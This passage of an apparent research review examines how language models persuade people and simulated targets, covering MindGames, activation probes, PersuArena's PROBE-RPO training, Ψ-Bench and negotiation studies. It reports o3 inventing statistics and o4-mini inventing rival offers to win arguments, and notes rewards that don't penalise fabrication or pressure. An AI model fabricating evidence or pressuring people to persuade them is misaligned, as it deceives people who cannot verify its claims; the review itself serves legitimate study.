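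With people as targets, o3 was the better persuader in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only in the shown condition. The samples are small because the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't match their values. That removed 65 of o3's 83 games in the shown condition of the third experiment, so its 94% win rate there comes from only 18 games, 17 of them wins. With the dropped games included, o3's lead in the shown condition remained significant in both experiments, and its lead in the hidden condition of the third also became significant.

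The persuaders behaved differently when their targets were people. The next table gives the average number of questions they asked per game in the hidden condition about what the target knew or valued.

| Target | People: questions | People: facts revealed | o3: questions | o3: facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People with assigned values | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
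| People with their own views | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Both kinds of persuader asked far fewer questions of people than of the bot. o3 nearly stopped asking but still won about half of its games. With role-playing targets, it did roughly the opposite of what a careful persuader would do, asking 2.2 questions per game when it could already see the answers and only 0.4 when it couldn't.

### Does persuasion work without a model of the target?

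Moore and colleagues conclude that planning theory of mind and persuasion are separate abilities, because o3 was good at persuasion but showed no sign of planning theory of mind. They suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

To test this, they calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts that persuaders gave to people. In the hidden condition with role-playing targets, o3's facts would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, although o3 persuaded 51% of the people. So o3 mostly didn't succeed by choosing the right facts. But the human persuaders' facts would also have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, compared with their actual success rate of 34%. So people, too, persuade each other mostly by other means, and the calculation doesn't show a difference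 in how o3 and people think.

The human targets could have changed their choices for several reasons. When two options are equally good, the bot keeps its first choice, but a person may go along with the persuader. People also volunteer what they want, and a persuader can change how much they care about it. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because role-playing targets made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%.

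Invented details may have helped o3 as well. It told one target that a wider lunch menu would lead to 15–20% food waste, and another that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal raised or lowered each outcome. The bot ignores such embellishments, but a person can't check them. These examples come from published transcripts, so they don't show how often o3 made things up or how much that helped.

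Message length doesn't seem to explain o3's lead, even though its messages were more than twice as long as people's. In the experiment with assigned values, the lead remained after the researchers adjusted for message length and the number of facts, and longer messages were associated with less success. Larger experiments on persuading people point to information as the main source of AI's advantage, but MindGames gives persuaders only nine true facts.

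The paper's title claims more than these results establish. The bot experiment shows that o3 is bad at finding out what an uncooperative target wants and using it. The researchers acknowledge that this could reflect a limit on multi-step planning or trouble with a partner that never volunteers anything, among other explanations. A model can also persuade people without asking questions and still have some idea of what they want. When one target said that the health of the oceans mattered most, o3 rebuilt its case for proposal B around reefs and ocean acidification, which looks like adaptation. In the third experiment, o3 also won far more often when it could see the target's survey answers, although this difference was no longer significant when the dropped games were included.

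One way to settle the matter would be to show o3 survey answers from someone other than the target. If it still persuaded just as many targets, its picture of them would not be contributing to its success.

Modelling the target may make persuaders more effective, even if they can manage without it. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a persuader model that receives information about its opponent's state of mind during training and use. The paper reports that this made the model's arguments more varied and effective, but the opponents were other language models.

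### Unable to ask, or unlikely to?

A model might fail in the hidden condition because it can't work out what to ask, or because it can but doesn't unless prompted. In 2025, Moore and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving models increasing amounts of help. They ran only 20 games at each level of help.

| Help given | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | o1-preview won about 20% |
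| A hint that it might ask about the target's knowledge and values | No real improvement |
| A transcript of a perfectly played game | o1-preview won 60% |
| A menu offering only questions and disclosures | o1-preview won 80% |

With the menu, o1-preview did about as well as when it could see what the target knew and wanted. It could evidently use the target's answers, so much of its failure came from not asking. But the sample game also showed it how to withhold facts, and the menu discouraged speeches, so it probably improved in other ways besides asking questions.

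For other models, asking questions wasn't enough. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only with the menu. Models without this kind of reasoning asked many more questions when given help, in some cases covering everything the target knew and valued in every game, but won no more often. Without any help, o3 asked the bot almost five questions per game and still lost nearly every time. One plausible reason is that the answers came too late, after the persuader had already revealed the wrong facts.

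Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is part of theory of mind, because it requires realising that the other party may know and want different things. This is reasonable, but people also need help learning to ask. Counsellors spend a good deal of their training on asking before they advise, and nobody takes this as evidence that beginners can't understand other minds.

### Evidence from newer models

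No MindGames results seem to have been published for models newer than o3, which is now well behind the best models. The closest test is in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), where models had to make characters hold particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, for instance by sending someone away before moving a coffee machine. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and did better than the 40 human participants. However, the characters always go where the model sends them, and the model has no need to ask them anything. The result therefore suggests that newer models can plan changes to someone's beliefs, a skill closer to what MindGames tests in its shown condition than in its hidden one.

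Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models ask for missing information, though not in order to persuade anyone. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, they gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, real requests that lacked important details. The models asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of cases, which the researchers attribute partly to training that rewards immediate answers. After they trained a model to ask, it obtained missing information in over 88% of vague requests and didn't pester users whose requests were already complete. So training can at least partly correct the failure to ask. Liu and colleagues also trained a persuader model that learned to ask diagnostic questions.

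But models that do ask often ask the wrong questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models puzzles with up to four missing facts. The models nearly always noticed that something was missing, but they tended to underestimate how much. In logic puzzles that lacked two facts, no model picked the right two more than 40% of the time, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. They also tended to stop asking too soon.

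A bad first question did little harm in these puzzles. For most models, asking the right question second led to enough information almost as often as asking it first. An early mistake does more harm in MindGames, because the model can't undo a premature sales pitch.

Models have similar problems when they ask people what they want. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), all the models asked simulated users about their preferences, but none recovered more than 54% of those preferences. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said clearly. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested models as interviewers finding out what a client needed. When GPT-5.2 was prompted to reason step by step, 43% of its probing questions uncovered a need, up from 22%. But the prompting didn't always help models uncover more needs overall, since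 a model might stop earlier or keep asking about the easy ones.

Together, these studies indicate that reluctance to ask questions only partly explains poor performance in the hidden condition. Newer models might do much better than o3 there, especially if told to ask first, but they would still have to choose good questions and stop asking once they had enough information.

### What a model registers as it reads

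A persuader model's messages don't show everything it has detected about the target. For example, it might detect that the target is losing patience without changing its approach. Researchers can look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the target has been persuaded. If a probe works on new conversations, the activations contain information about what it was trained to detect.

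In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed dialogues written by GPT-4o, using only about 100 examples per category. One probe estimated whether persuasion had succeeded, five estimated the target's personality traits, and another classified the persuader's appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility. They then tested the probes on the charity conversations and on a separate set of dialogues written by language models.

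The probe for success followed the course of a conversation fairly well. In one failed charity appeal, its estimate dropped sharply when the target refused but rose again when the target said a friendly goodbye, so the estimate partly reflected politeness rather than agreement. The probe was most accurate around the middle of the charity conversations, where people usually said whether they would donate. In the synthetic dialogues, it was accurate only near the end, because the simulated targets stayed sceptical until they gave in during the last turn or two. Training a persuader on such targets might wrongly teach it that resistance lasts until the end.

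The evidence on personality is weaker. No method was consistently best at predicting people's self-reported traits, and a short chat about a charity may contain few clues. Very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism scores early in a conversation helped flag people who would refuse. But in one conversation, the agreeableness score fell when the target asked a clarifying question. The probe may therefore be detecting how cooperative someone sounds at that moment rather than a personality trait, though that would still be useful to a persuader.

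The probed model only read these conversations and wasn't trying to persuade anyone. The probes show that even a small model's activations contain some information about how persuasion is going, but not that a model uses this information to choose its next message. Probing a model while it plays the hidden version of MindGames could test that. If its activations contained the values the target had stated, but its next message didn't reflect them, the model would be failing to use information it had.

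## Training a model against four kinds of resistance: PersuArena

Researchers have tried several ways to train language models to handle resistance better. In *Persuading across Diverse Domains*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 76,000 short conversations about everyday persuasion, such as talking someone into installing a home alarm. Before each of the persuader's messages, GPT-4 wrote a note on what the target seemed to want and which tactic to try next. They trained a smaller model, PersuGPT, to write both the notes and the messages. They then had PersuGPT draft pairs of replies and simulate how the conversation would continue after each, and trained it to prefer the reply with the better continuation.

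ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred PersuGPT's messages to GPT-4's 60.4% of the time. A model trained only on the conversations won 46.7% of its comparisons, and adding the notes raised this only to 47.8%, so most of the improvement came from looking ahead. But the judge only compared how good the messages looked, and nobody measured whether they changed a target's mind. All of these models are also long out of date.

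Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained models on data about which of eleven psychological tactics had worked. Each model tried to convince a copy of itself of something false, for instance that a society of British artists had adopted Thai as its official language. The training helped little when the models had to choose a tactic themselves. Success rose from 29.0% to 30.2% for one model and from 68.1% to 69.6% for another, but fell from 44.4% to 40.8% for a third. Because the persuader wrote only one message, it could learn to fit its tactic to the false claim but not to the target's resistance.

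In *Battling against Tough Resister*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained both the persuader and the resister. One small model chose the persuader's tactics and another chose the resister's, while larger language models turned these choices into messages. The two sides played a zero-sum game, so the persuader faced an opponent that kept improving. Against simulated writers of hate speech, the trained persuader succeeded in 60% of conversations with weak resisters, 56% with medium ones and 49% with tough ones. The best rival methods reached 58%, 52% and 44%, so the training helped most against tough resisters. But the resisters learned only tactics and were assigned no reason to resist, so nobody could check whether the persuader had correctly diagnosed their resistance.

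### Targets with a hidden reason to resist

PersuArena, a simulation by Liu and colleagues, has 120 test scenarios about healthcare, money, work, education and personal relationships. A language model plays the target and follows a profile that includes one of four kinds of resistance. The persuader never sees this profile.

| Kind of resistance | Why the target resists | What should help | Scenarios |
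|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | It is very sure of its view | Evidence | 45 |
| Identity threat | Its position is part of who it is | A way to change without losing face | 36 |
| Autonomy resistance | It dislikes pressure, however good the argument | Choice-framing | 22 |
| Ambivalent avoidance | It has conflicting motives | Naming the conflict and resolving it | 17 |

Of the people the blood-donation volunteer phoned, Dana could fit the first or third row, and Ruth fits the fourth. Omar, who is indifferent, fits none of the rows. The stakes are also high in 95% of the test scenarios, so PersuArena provides little information about indifferent targets.

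In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to persuade Dr Marcus Webb to give up a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. Webb is sure of his methods and suspicious of administrators. He also secretly fears that a change would reopen a review of two complications linked to his protocol. The officer knows the hospital could lose its top-level trauma status if Webb refuses. This is the officer's strongest argument, but it would make Webb resist more because it suggests the change is meant to benefit administrators. A good persuader would ask about his clinical objections first.

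After each message, the target works through a list of rules and applies the first one that fits:

1. If the persuader's last two messages added nothing new, it ends the conversation undecided.
2. If the persuader hasn't made a concrete request yet, it keeps talking.
3. If the request conflicts with its values, it rejects the request.
4. If the request is reasonable, it accepts once the persuader has settled every important concern. It accepts conditionally if only an outside check remains, such as a price quote. It rejects the request if a core concern is still open and the last message did nothing about it, and otherwise keeps talking.
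5. If it needs time to think, it ends the conversation undecided.

A conversation can end with the target accepting, accepting conditionally, rejecting, or leaving undecided, or with the persuader running out of turns. Liu and colleagues report the last two outcomes together. They allow ten turns in the test, and only the target's third rejection is final. After a conditional acceptance, the persuader has about two turns to remove the condition.

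Under these rules, a persuader can gain an advantage without identifying the target's kind of resistance. All four kinds of target lose patience with repetition, so a persuader who makes a new argument every turn avoids one cause of failure. All four also consider a concern settled only if the persuader offers sound reasoning, concrete evidence or a better-suited request. Specific proposals should therefore help with every target, including those who mainly object to pressure.

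### Rewarding each turn

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat those that scored well. The obvious way to score a persuader is by whether the target accepts, but that final decision doesn't show which of the persuader's messages made the difference.

PROBE-RPO, Liu and colleagues' training method, builds on GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The persuader plays each scenario four times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt ends in acceptance, with a reward of +3, and three end undecided, with −1 each. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the successful attempt's advantage is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. Training then makes every message in the successful attempt more likely, including any bad ones. If all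 four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to training. This happened in 21% of groups when the researchers rewarded only the finished conversation.

PROBE-RPO therefore also measures the target's reaction after every turn. The researchers copy the conversation so far and put three yes/no questions to the target in the copy. They ask whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is using effective and suitable tactics, and whether it is more open to the proposal than before. They then discard the copy, so the questions can't affect the real conversation. Because a language model gives every possible next word a probability, the researchers can read off how likely the target is to answer yes or no. Each answer's score is

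s = p(yes) − p(no),

which runs from −1 for a certain no to +1 for a certain yes. The target's belief, B, is the average of the three scores, and the persuader's reward for turn t is

r(t) = [B(t) − B(t−1)] / 2.

The researchers reward the change in belief, so the persuader gets no credit for a target that was friendly from the start. The rewards add up to half the difference between the target's final and initial beliefs, regardless of the number of turns. The persuader therefore can't increase its total reward by dragging out the conversation, or by lowering belief and raising it again.

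The total reward for a conversation is

R = goal + strategy + λ × (sum of the turn rewards).

The goal reward is +3 for acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for an undecided ending and −3 for rejection. Another language model reads the whole conversation and gives a strategy reward from −2 to +2, based on whether the persuader asked about the target's concerns, chose arguments that suited them and changed approach after pushback. The weight λ sets how much belief change counts and is 0.5 in the main version.

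To decide how much credit each message gets, the training adds the conversation's advantage to the belief changes from that turn onwards:

A(t) = A(outcome) + sum of [λr(s) − μ] for every turn s from t to the end.

Here A(outcome) is the advantage calculated from the goal and strategy rewards, and μ is the average weighted belief change per turn across the four attempts. Including later turns lets an opening question receive credit for a successful argument it made possible.

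The persuader was Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. It trained on nearly 1,500 other scenarios against the larger Qwen3-14B, which also played the target in the main test.

### One conversation, turn by turn

In scenario 112, a lab manager has to persuade the head of the lab to register a study plan in advance and repeat an experiment before submitting an important paper. The head of the lab resists pressure of any kind. The table shows the target's three scores after each of the trained model's messages.

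| Turn | What the persuader does | Understood | Suitable tactics | More open | Belief | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what lies behind the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Presents the step as a matter of credibility, not bureaucracy | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.98 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Proposes a 30-day plan without forms or committees | +0.99 | −0.64 | +1.00 | +0.45 | 0.716 |
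| 4 | Lets the target set the terms | +0.91 | +0.91 | +1.00 | +0.94 | 0.242 |
| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and the target accepts | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.032 |

The turn rewards add up to 1.0. In training, this conversation would have received 0.5 for belief change and 3 for acceptance, plus the strategy reward. The opening question received no reward at the time, but the credit formula would have given it a share of the later gains.

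Liu and colleagues see support for reactance theory in the fourth turn, where the target approves of the persuader's tactics only after getting control of the decision. But most of the change came in the third turn, when the persuader offered a short, convenient plan, which might have worked just as well on a busy scientist who didn't mind pressure.

Claude Haiku 4.5 presented the proposal to the same target in four different ways and offered the head of the lab a veto. By the sixth turn the target's belief had reached +1.0, but the target kept promising to review the plan and never decided. Liu and colleagues suggest that being given a veto creates less of a sense of ownership than setting the terms oneself, and that the question about tactics detected this. Yet belief can reach +1.0 only if the target answers yes to all three questions, so by then its answers no longer distinguished it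 from a target that was ready to accept.

### What the training achieved

Training raised full acceptance from 5.0% to 52.5%, about twice the rate of the best model given only the written instructions. The comparison does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

| Persuader | Accepts | Accepts conditionally | Undecided | Rejects | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 5.7 |
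| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 35.8% | 33.3% | 5.8% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0% | 20.0% | 54.2% | 10.8% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, goal and strategy rewards only | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, goal reward only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, belief reward only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% | 7.0 |

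Training mainly made the model better at getting a decision. Before training, it was rarely rejected, but two-thirds of its conversations ended with no decision. After training, many of these conversations ended in acceptance, while rejections roughly doubled. Counting conditional acceptances as successes shrinks the trained model's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 from 27 percentage points to 12. The trained model had practised turning conditional acceptances into full ones under PersuArena's rules, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had only been given a description of the rules. Still, the trained model won full acceptance in 42% of the 62 scenarios in which none of the five untrained models did.

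The fairest test of the belief reward is a comparison with the same model trained on only the goal and strategy rewards. Adding the belief reward raised the score by 16.7 points, but this may partly reflect faster learning. The version without it improved from 21.7% after 60 training steps to 35.8% after 80, and the researchers didn't test it after that. They also picked the best version from each training run using the same 120 scenarios on which they report the results, which tends to inflate the scores.

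### Avoidance and indecision

The gains varied a good deal with the kind of resistance. The table shows how often each persuader won full acceptance.

| Kind of resistance | Qwen3-4B before training | Qwen3-4B after training | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity threat (36 scenarios) | 5.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Entrenched belief (45) | 6.7% | 60.0% | 22.2% |
| Autonomy resistance (22) | 4.5% | 40.9% | 18.2% |
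| Ambivalent avoidance (17) | 0.0% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The trained model persuaded only 4 of the 17 avoidant targets, no more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The other 13 didn't refuse, but they accepted conditionally or never decided. Avoidance was the most common kind of resistance in the training scenarios, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain this result. A model that has learned to press for commitment may be poorly suited to targets that find committing difficult. The rules also make it easy to avoid deciding, since any target can end the conversation by asking for time to think.

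With only 17 scenarios, though, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 10% and 47%. The ranking also depends on which model plays the target. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 60 of the scenarios with two other models as targets, and the trained persuader won full acceptance at these rates:

| Kind of resistance | Qwen3-14B as target | GPT-5.6 Luna as target | Claude Haiku 4.5 as target |
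|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief (24 scenarios) | 58.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Identity threat (20) | 65.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Autonomy resistance (8) | 37.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Ambivalent avoidance (8) | 12.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 plays the target, identity threat is the hardest kind of resistance to overcome and autonomy resistance is the easiest. The same written profile evidently produces different behaviour in different models, so PersuArena doesn't show that ambivalent people are the hardest to persuade.

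The trained model's overall advantage carries over better to new target models. It won full acceptance from 75% of the targets played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with at most 38% and 28% for the untrained persuaders. It had never practised against either model, so it hadn't only learned the quirks of Qwen3-14B. However, if conditional acceptances also count as successes, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well as a persuader against Claude Haiku 4.5.

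### When belief change counts too much

Although the belief reward helped, full acceptance fell to 30.0% when Liu and colleagues doubled its weight, λ, from 0.5 to 1. Targets had the same average final belief, +0.67, under both weights. But when a target's final belief was above 0.5, the version with the smaller weight won full acceptance 67% of the time, compared with only 38.5% for the version with the larger weight.

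The belief questions barely distinguish full acceptance from conditional acceptance. With λ at 0.5, the belief reward averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. This makes sense because a target whose only remaining condition is checking a document has already changed its belief. The goal reward separates the two outcomes by 2 points, but a larger λ reduces the weight of that difference in training. Doubling λ raised the belief reward's share of the training signal from about 16% to 27%.

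The belief reward also favours different behaviour. The researchers labelled thirteen kinds of persuasive move in 5,108 messages. Open questions about the target's concerns were associated with the largest gains in belief but had no significant link with acceptance. Practical details, such as who would do what by when, were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance but the smallest gains in belief. Scenario 112 is therefore unusual, because its practical plan produced most of the change in belief. A persuader trained with too much weight on the belief reward learns to make targets feel understood without settling the details that let them commit.

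This problem was hard to notice during training because the version with λ at 1 had the highest acceptance rate on the training scenarios, even as its results on new ones got worse. Choosing λ by performance on the training scenarios would have led to the wrong value.

PersuArena also can't show whether acceptance lasts, because the conversation ends as soon as the target accepts. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a persuader for charity appeals that loses reward if the simulated donor retracts a commitment. Adding a similar penalty to PersuArena, and continuing the conversation for a few turns after acceptance, might discourage a persuader from rushing an ambivalent target.

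### Did the model learn to adapt?

About 80% of the trained model's opening messages contain an open question about the target's concerns. The model then asks fewer questions and offers more practical details and requests for commitment, which peak in the middle of the conversation. Liu and colleagues call this pattern "diagnose-then-act" and say that the model learned it without explicit instructions about the stages of a conversation.

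That is hard to accept, because the prompt told every persuader to diagnose first, build a case before making a request, and switch to a different angle within two turns of pushback. The strategy reward then favoured asking first and switching. The small model didn't discover the pattern for itself, though the training may well have taught it to follow the prompt's advice.

The pattern also may not be adaptation, because the model could be following a fixed script with everyone. Liu and colleagues report how the moves change from turn to turn but not how they differ between kinds of resistance. A breakdown by kind would show whether the model offers evidence to targets with entrenched beliefs and choice to those who resist pressure. Questions weren't linked to acceptance, which also raises doubts about how much the diagnosis helps. Practical details were, but this is weak evidence that they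 persuade, since persuaders may get to the details only once a target is nearly convinced.

It is even less clear whether people would respond as these targets do. No people served as targets, and no human study checked whether the profiles were realistic. The targets' answers to the belief questions were nearly always close to a certain yes or a certain no, so their beliefs tended to flip. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* recorded people's beliefs during conversations with GPT-5 and found that they followed varied paths. Those records would be a good check on whether the sudden changes in belief in PersuArena are realistic.

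A persuader might also succeed by making things up. The prompt doesn't forbid inventing evidence, and the target has no way to check it. The reward also doesn't penalise pressure. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about whether the target feels pressured and rewarding the persuader when that feeling declines, but they haven't tried it.

### Fitting arguments to a person

PersuArena never shows persuaders the target's profile, so it can't measure how much they would gain from correctly diagnosing the target's resistance. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared persuaders with and without a profile, but its profiles describe the target's personality, work, interests and way of speaking, not a reason for resisting. It tested ten models in three settings: debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, counselling, and asking a busy friend for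 a favour. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the targets and scored each conversation from 1 to 9 on its quality, how well the persuader tailored its messages, and how much the persuader influenced the target.

Most models wrote good messages but had only moderate influence. GPT-5.1 did best, with an average influence score of 5.79. When Han and colleagues showed the persuaders the target's profile, influence scores rose by 18% on average. Any profile might prompt a model to write more personally, so to test whether the information itself mattered, they also gave two persuaders the profile of a very different person. A similar control would help to explain o3's success in MindGames. The table shows DeepSeek-v3.2's influence scores when it was the persuader.

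| Profile the persuader receives | Debate | Counselling | Favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 |
| Someone else's | 5.17 | 5.44 | 3.08 |
| One that a small model infers from the conversation | 5.70 | 5.64 | 3.82 |
| The target's own | 5.87 | 5.50 | 4.53 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the profile has to be accurate. This is clearly true of favours, where the wrong profile did harm and the right one helped a lot. But in debates the wrong profile produced about a third of the benefit of the right one, and in counselling it worked nearly as well as the right one. Knowing the person may matter more when the persuader wants something from them than when it is giving advice.

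The inferred profiles came from a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to guess a target's profile from the conversation. In debates, its guesses scored 52 out of 100 for similarity to the true profile, only slightly above the 47 for deliberately wrong profiles. Yet they brought most of the benefit of the true profile in debates and worked better than it in counselling. Han and colleagues suggest that the small model picks out the facts that matter to the discussion. If so, a persuader can do well with a rough profile of the target, as long as it includes those facts.

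The published conversations include both successes and failures. One target, who mentioned being a lab technician used to testing models, believed that life is a show we put on for our own amusement. GPT-5.1 replied that the idea was useful for coping but that, as a lab technician would know, good models have to fit the data. The target agreed. In another conversation, a woman who wanted to stop overeating sweets told Qwen3-32B that she had already tried journaling and setting rules, and that stress wasn't the cause. It responded with a sensory exercise for shifting attention away from cravings, which she doubted would stop what felt like a physical pull. Han and colleagues attributed this to a poor match with her results-oriented personality, but the model could have done better just by asking what she had found hard about the earlier methods.

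*Ψ-Bench* measures how well a persuader tailors its approach to a person, and this skill may not help against a particular kind of resistance. All the targets in a given setting get the same added instruction to resist, so the persuader has no differences in resistance to diagnose. Longer conversations also don't necessarily improve tailoring. In six-turn debates, tailoring scores levelled off before influence scores did, so the later gains in influence probably had other causes.

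Unlike Liu and colleagues, Han and colleagues compared their simulated targets with people. Five participants described themselves and debated with a model in 50 conversations. Simulated targets given the same descriptions then debated with the same model. The average influence scores were close, at 4.94 for people and 4.77 for the simulations. But the correlation between the paired scores was only about .45, so even a target built from someone's own description is a rough guide to how that person will respond.

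## Angry opponents and uncooperative customers

Disputes are useful for studying hostility because both sides start with a grievance. In KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes, two people argue over a basketball jersey. The buyer ordered it online for a sick nephew and feels cheated, while the seller feels wrongly accused. They have to settle whether the buyer gets a refund, whether each side takes down a bad review of the other, and who apologises.

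### Interests, rights and power

In 1988 the negotiation researchers William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg distinguished three ways of handling a dispute. The parties can talk about what each needs (interests), argue about who is right under some rule or standard (rights), or threaten and coerce each other (power). *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding scheme based on this idea to compare human disputes with simulated ones. The examples below are invented.

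| Group | Move | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Interests | "He's in hospital, and I wanted to cheer him up." |
| Cooperative | Proposal | "What if I refunded half?" |
| Cooperative | Concession | "All right, I'll take my review down." |
| Cooperative | Positive expectations | "I'm sure we can sort this out." |
| Competitive | Rights | "My terms of sale rule out refunds." |
| Competitive | Power | "Pay me back or I'll report your shop." |
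| Neutral | Facts | "The parcel left on Monday." |
| Neutral | Procedure | "Can we deal with the reviews first?" |
| Residual | Anything else | "Thank you." |

Reciprocating means answering a move with one of the same kind. Kwon and colleagues calculated how often each speaker reciprocated, along with two other rates:

- competitive reciprocity = competitive replies to competitive moves ÷ competitive moves received
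- de-escalation = all other replies to competitive moves ÷ competitive moves received
- escalation = competitive replies to other moves ÷ other moves received

Suppose a buyer makes 10 competitive moves and 20 others, and the seller replies competitively to 6 of the competitive moves and 3 of the others. The seller's competitive reciprocity is 60%, de-escalation is 40% and escalation is 15%. The gap between 60% and 15% shows that the seller's aggression depends on what the buyer does. A seller who replied competitively 30% of the time whatever the buyer said would look more skilful, with a de-escalation rate of 70%, despite not adapting at all.

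De-escalation also has a very broad meaning here. It includes generous offers, a bare "OK" and remarks about delivery dates, so a high de-escalation rate shows only that the speaker didn't retaliate.

### Disputes between people and between models

Kwon and colleagues took 248 human disputes from KODIS and simulated 1,000 more with language models. GPT-4o mini generated both sides of 500 disputes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same for 250 each. The researchers gave every simulated disputant a personality profile, written as a set of adjectives, and drew the profiles so that their overall mix matched that of the human participants.

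People generally answered competitive moves in kind more often than the models did, while the models returned cooperation more consistently. Among the models, GPT-4o mini reacted most strongly to competitive moves and was the quickest to escalate, whereas Claude mostly de-escalated and hardly ever escalated. People sometimes escalated and sometimes de-escalated.

Kwon and colleagues count these differences against the models because they wanted to know whether models can substitute for people. For a persuader, Claude's habit of rarely attacking may well be better than the human one, since competitive replies can lead to escalating mutual attacks, and trained bill collectors learn to stay calm with angry debtors. But a model with a fixed polite manner would also rarely attack anyone. The study relates settlements to personality and role, so it can't show whether the calmer replies produced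 better deals.

Among both people and models, sellers, who were accused of cheating, answered competitive remarks in kind more often than buyers did. After adjusting for personality, the gap in this competitive reciprocity was about 17 percentage points among people and between 15 and 27 points for the three models.

None of the five personality traits measured reliably predicted how often people escalated. GPT-4o mini and Claude, however, escalated less when given a more agreeable profile, and with all three models the agreeable side got a worse settlement. A few adjectives in a prompt can evidently change a simulated opponent's behaviour more than the corresponding trait changes a person's, and this is a reason for caution about the simulated targets in PersuArena and *Ψ-Bench*.

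The models' strategies also changed less over the conversation than people's did. People began mainly with facts, then talked more about needs, proposals and concessions, and ended with thanks and apologies. The models mostly started with proposals and made concessions early. Only Claude spent much time on facts at the start. Gemini kept making proposals throughout, while GPT-4o mini appealed to rights often throughout the conversation.

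In one published dispute between two copies of Claude, the buyer's first message demands an apology and the removal of the seller's review. The two sides accuse each other of lying and trade conditional offers, but neither ever mentions the nephew. Eventually the seller agrees to apologise, both reviews come down and the buyer gives up the refund.

The prompt probably explains part of this. It instructed the models to offer a compromise whenever they rejected an offer and to negotiate over at least three issues, so their early proposals and concessions may just follow those instructions. It also instructed them to change strategy if the other side clearly refused something. The human pattern may not be adaptation either, since people may open with the facts and close with thanks whatever the other side does. The rates of reciprocity and escalation are better evidence of adaptation because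 they link each reply to the move before it.

GPT-4o assigned the labels, with 81% accuracy on 25 conversations that people had checked. All three disputants are now old models. Each faced only itself, so GPT-4o mini had a more aggressive opponent than Claude did. Testing every model against the same angry opponents would be fairer.

### Listening and leverage in bargaining

People also show interest in the other side's situation in calmer negotiations. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models negotiate the price of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. Four OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, each played both sides in 100 negotiations.

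Active listening and empathetic probing made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of any model's. This category resembles a counsellor's open questions and reflections. Anchoring, which means opening with an extreme price and conceding gradually, made up half of GPT-4.1-nano's strategies, compared with 18% of people's. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini tended to build rapport and manage expectations, so they were friendly but found out little. o4-mini also invented rival offers or other alternatives in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for people.

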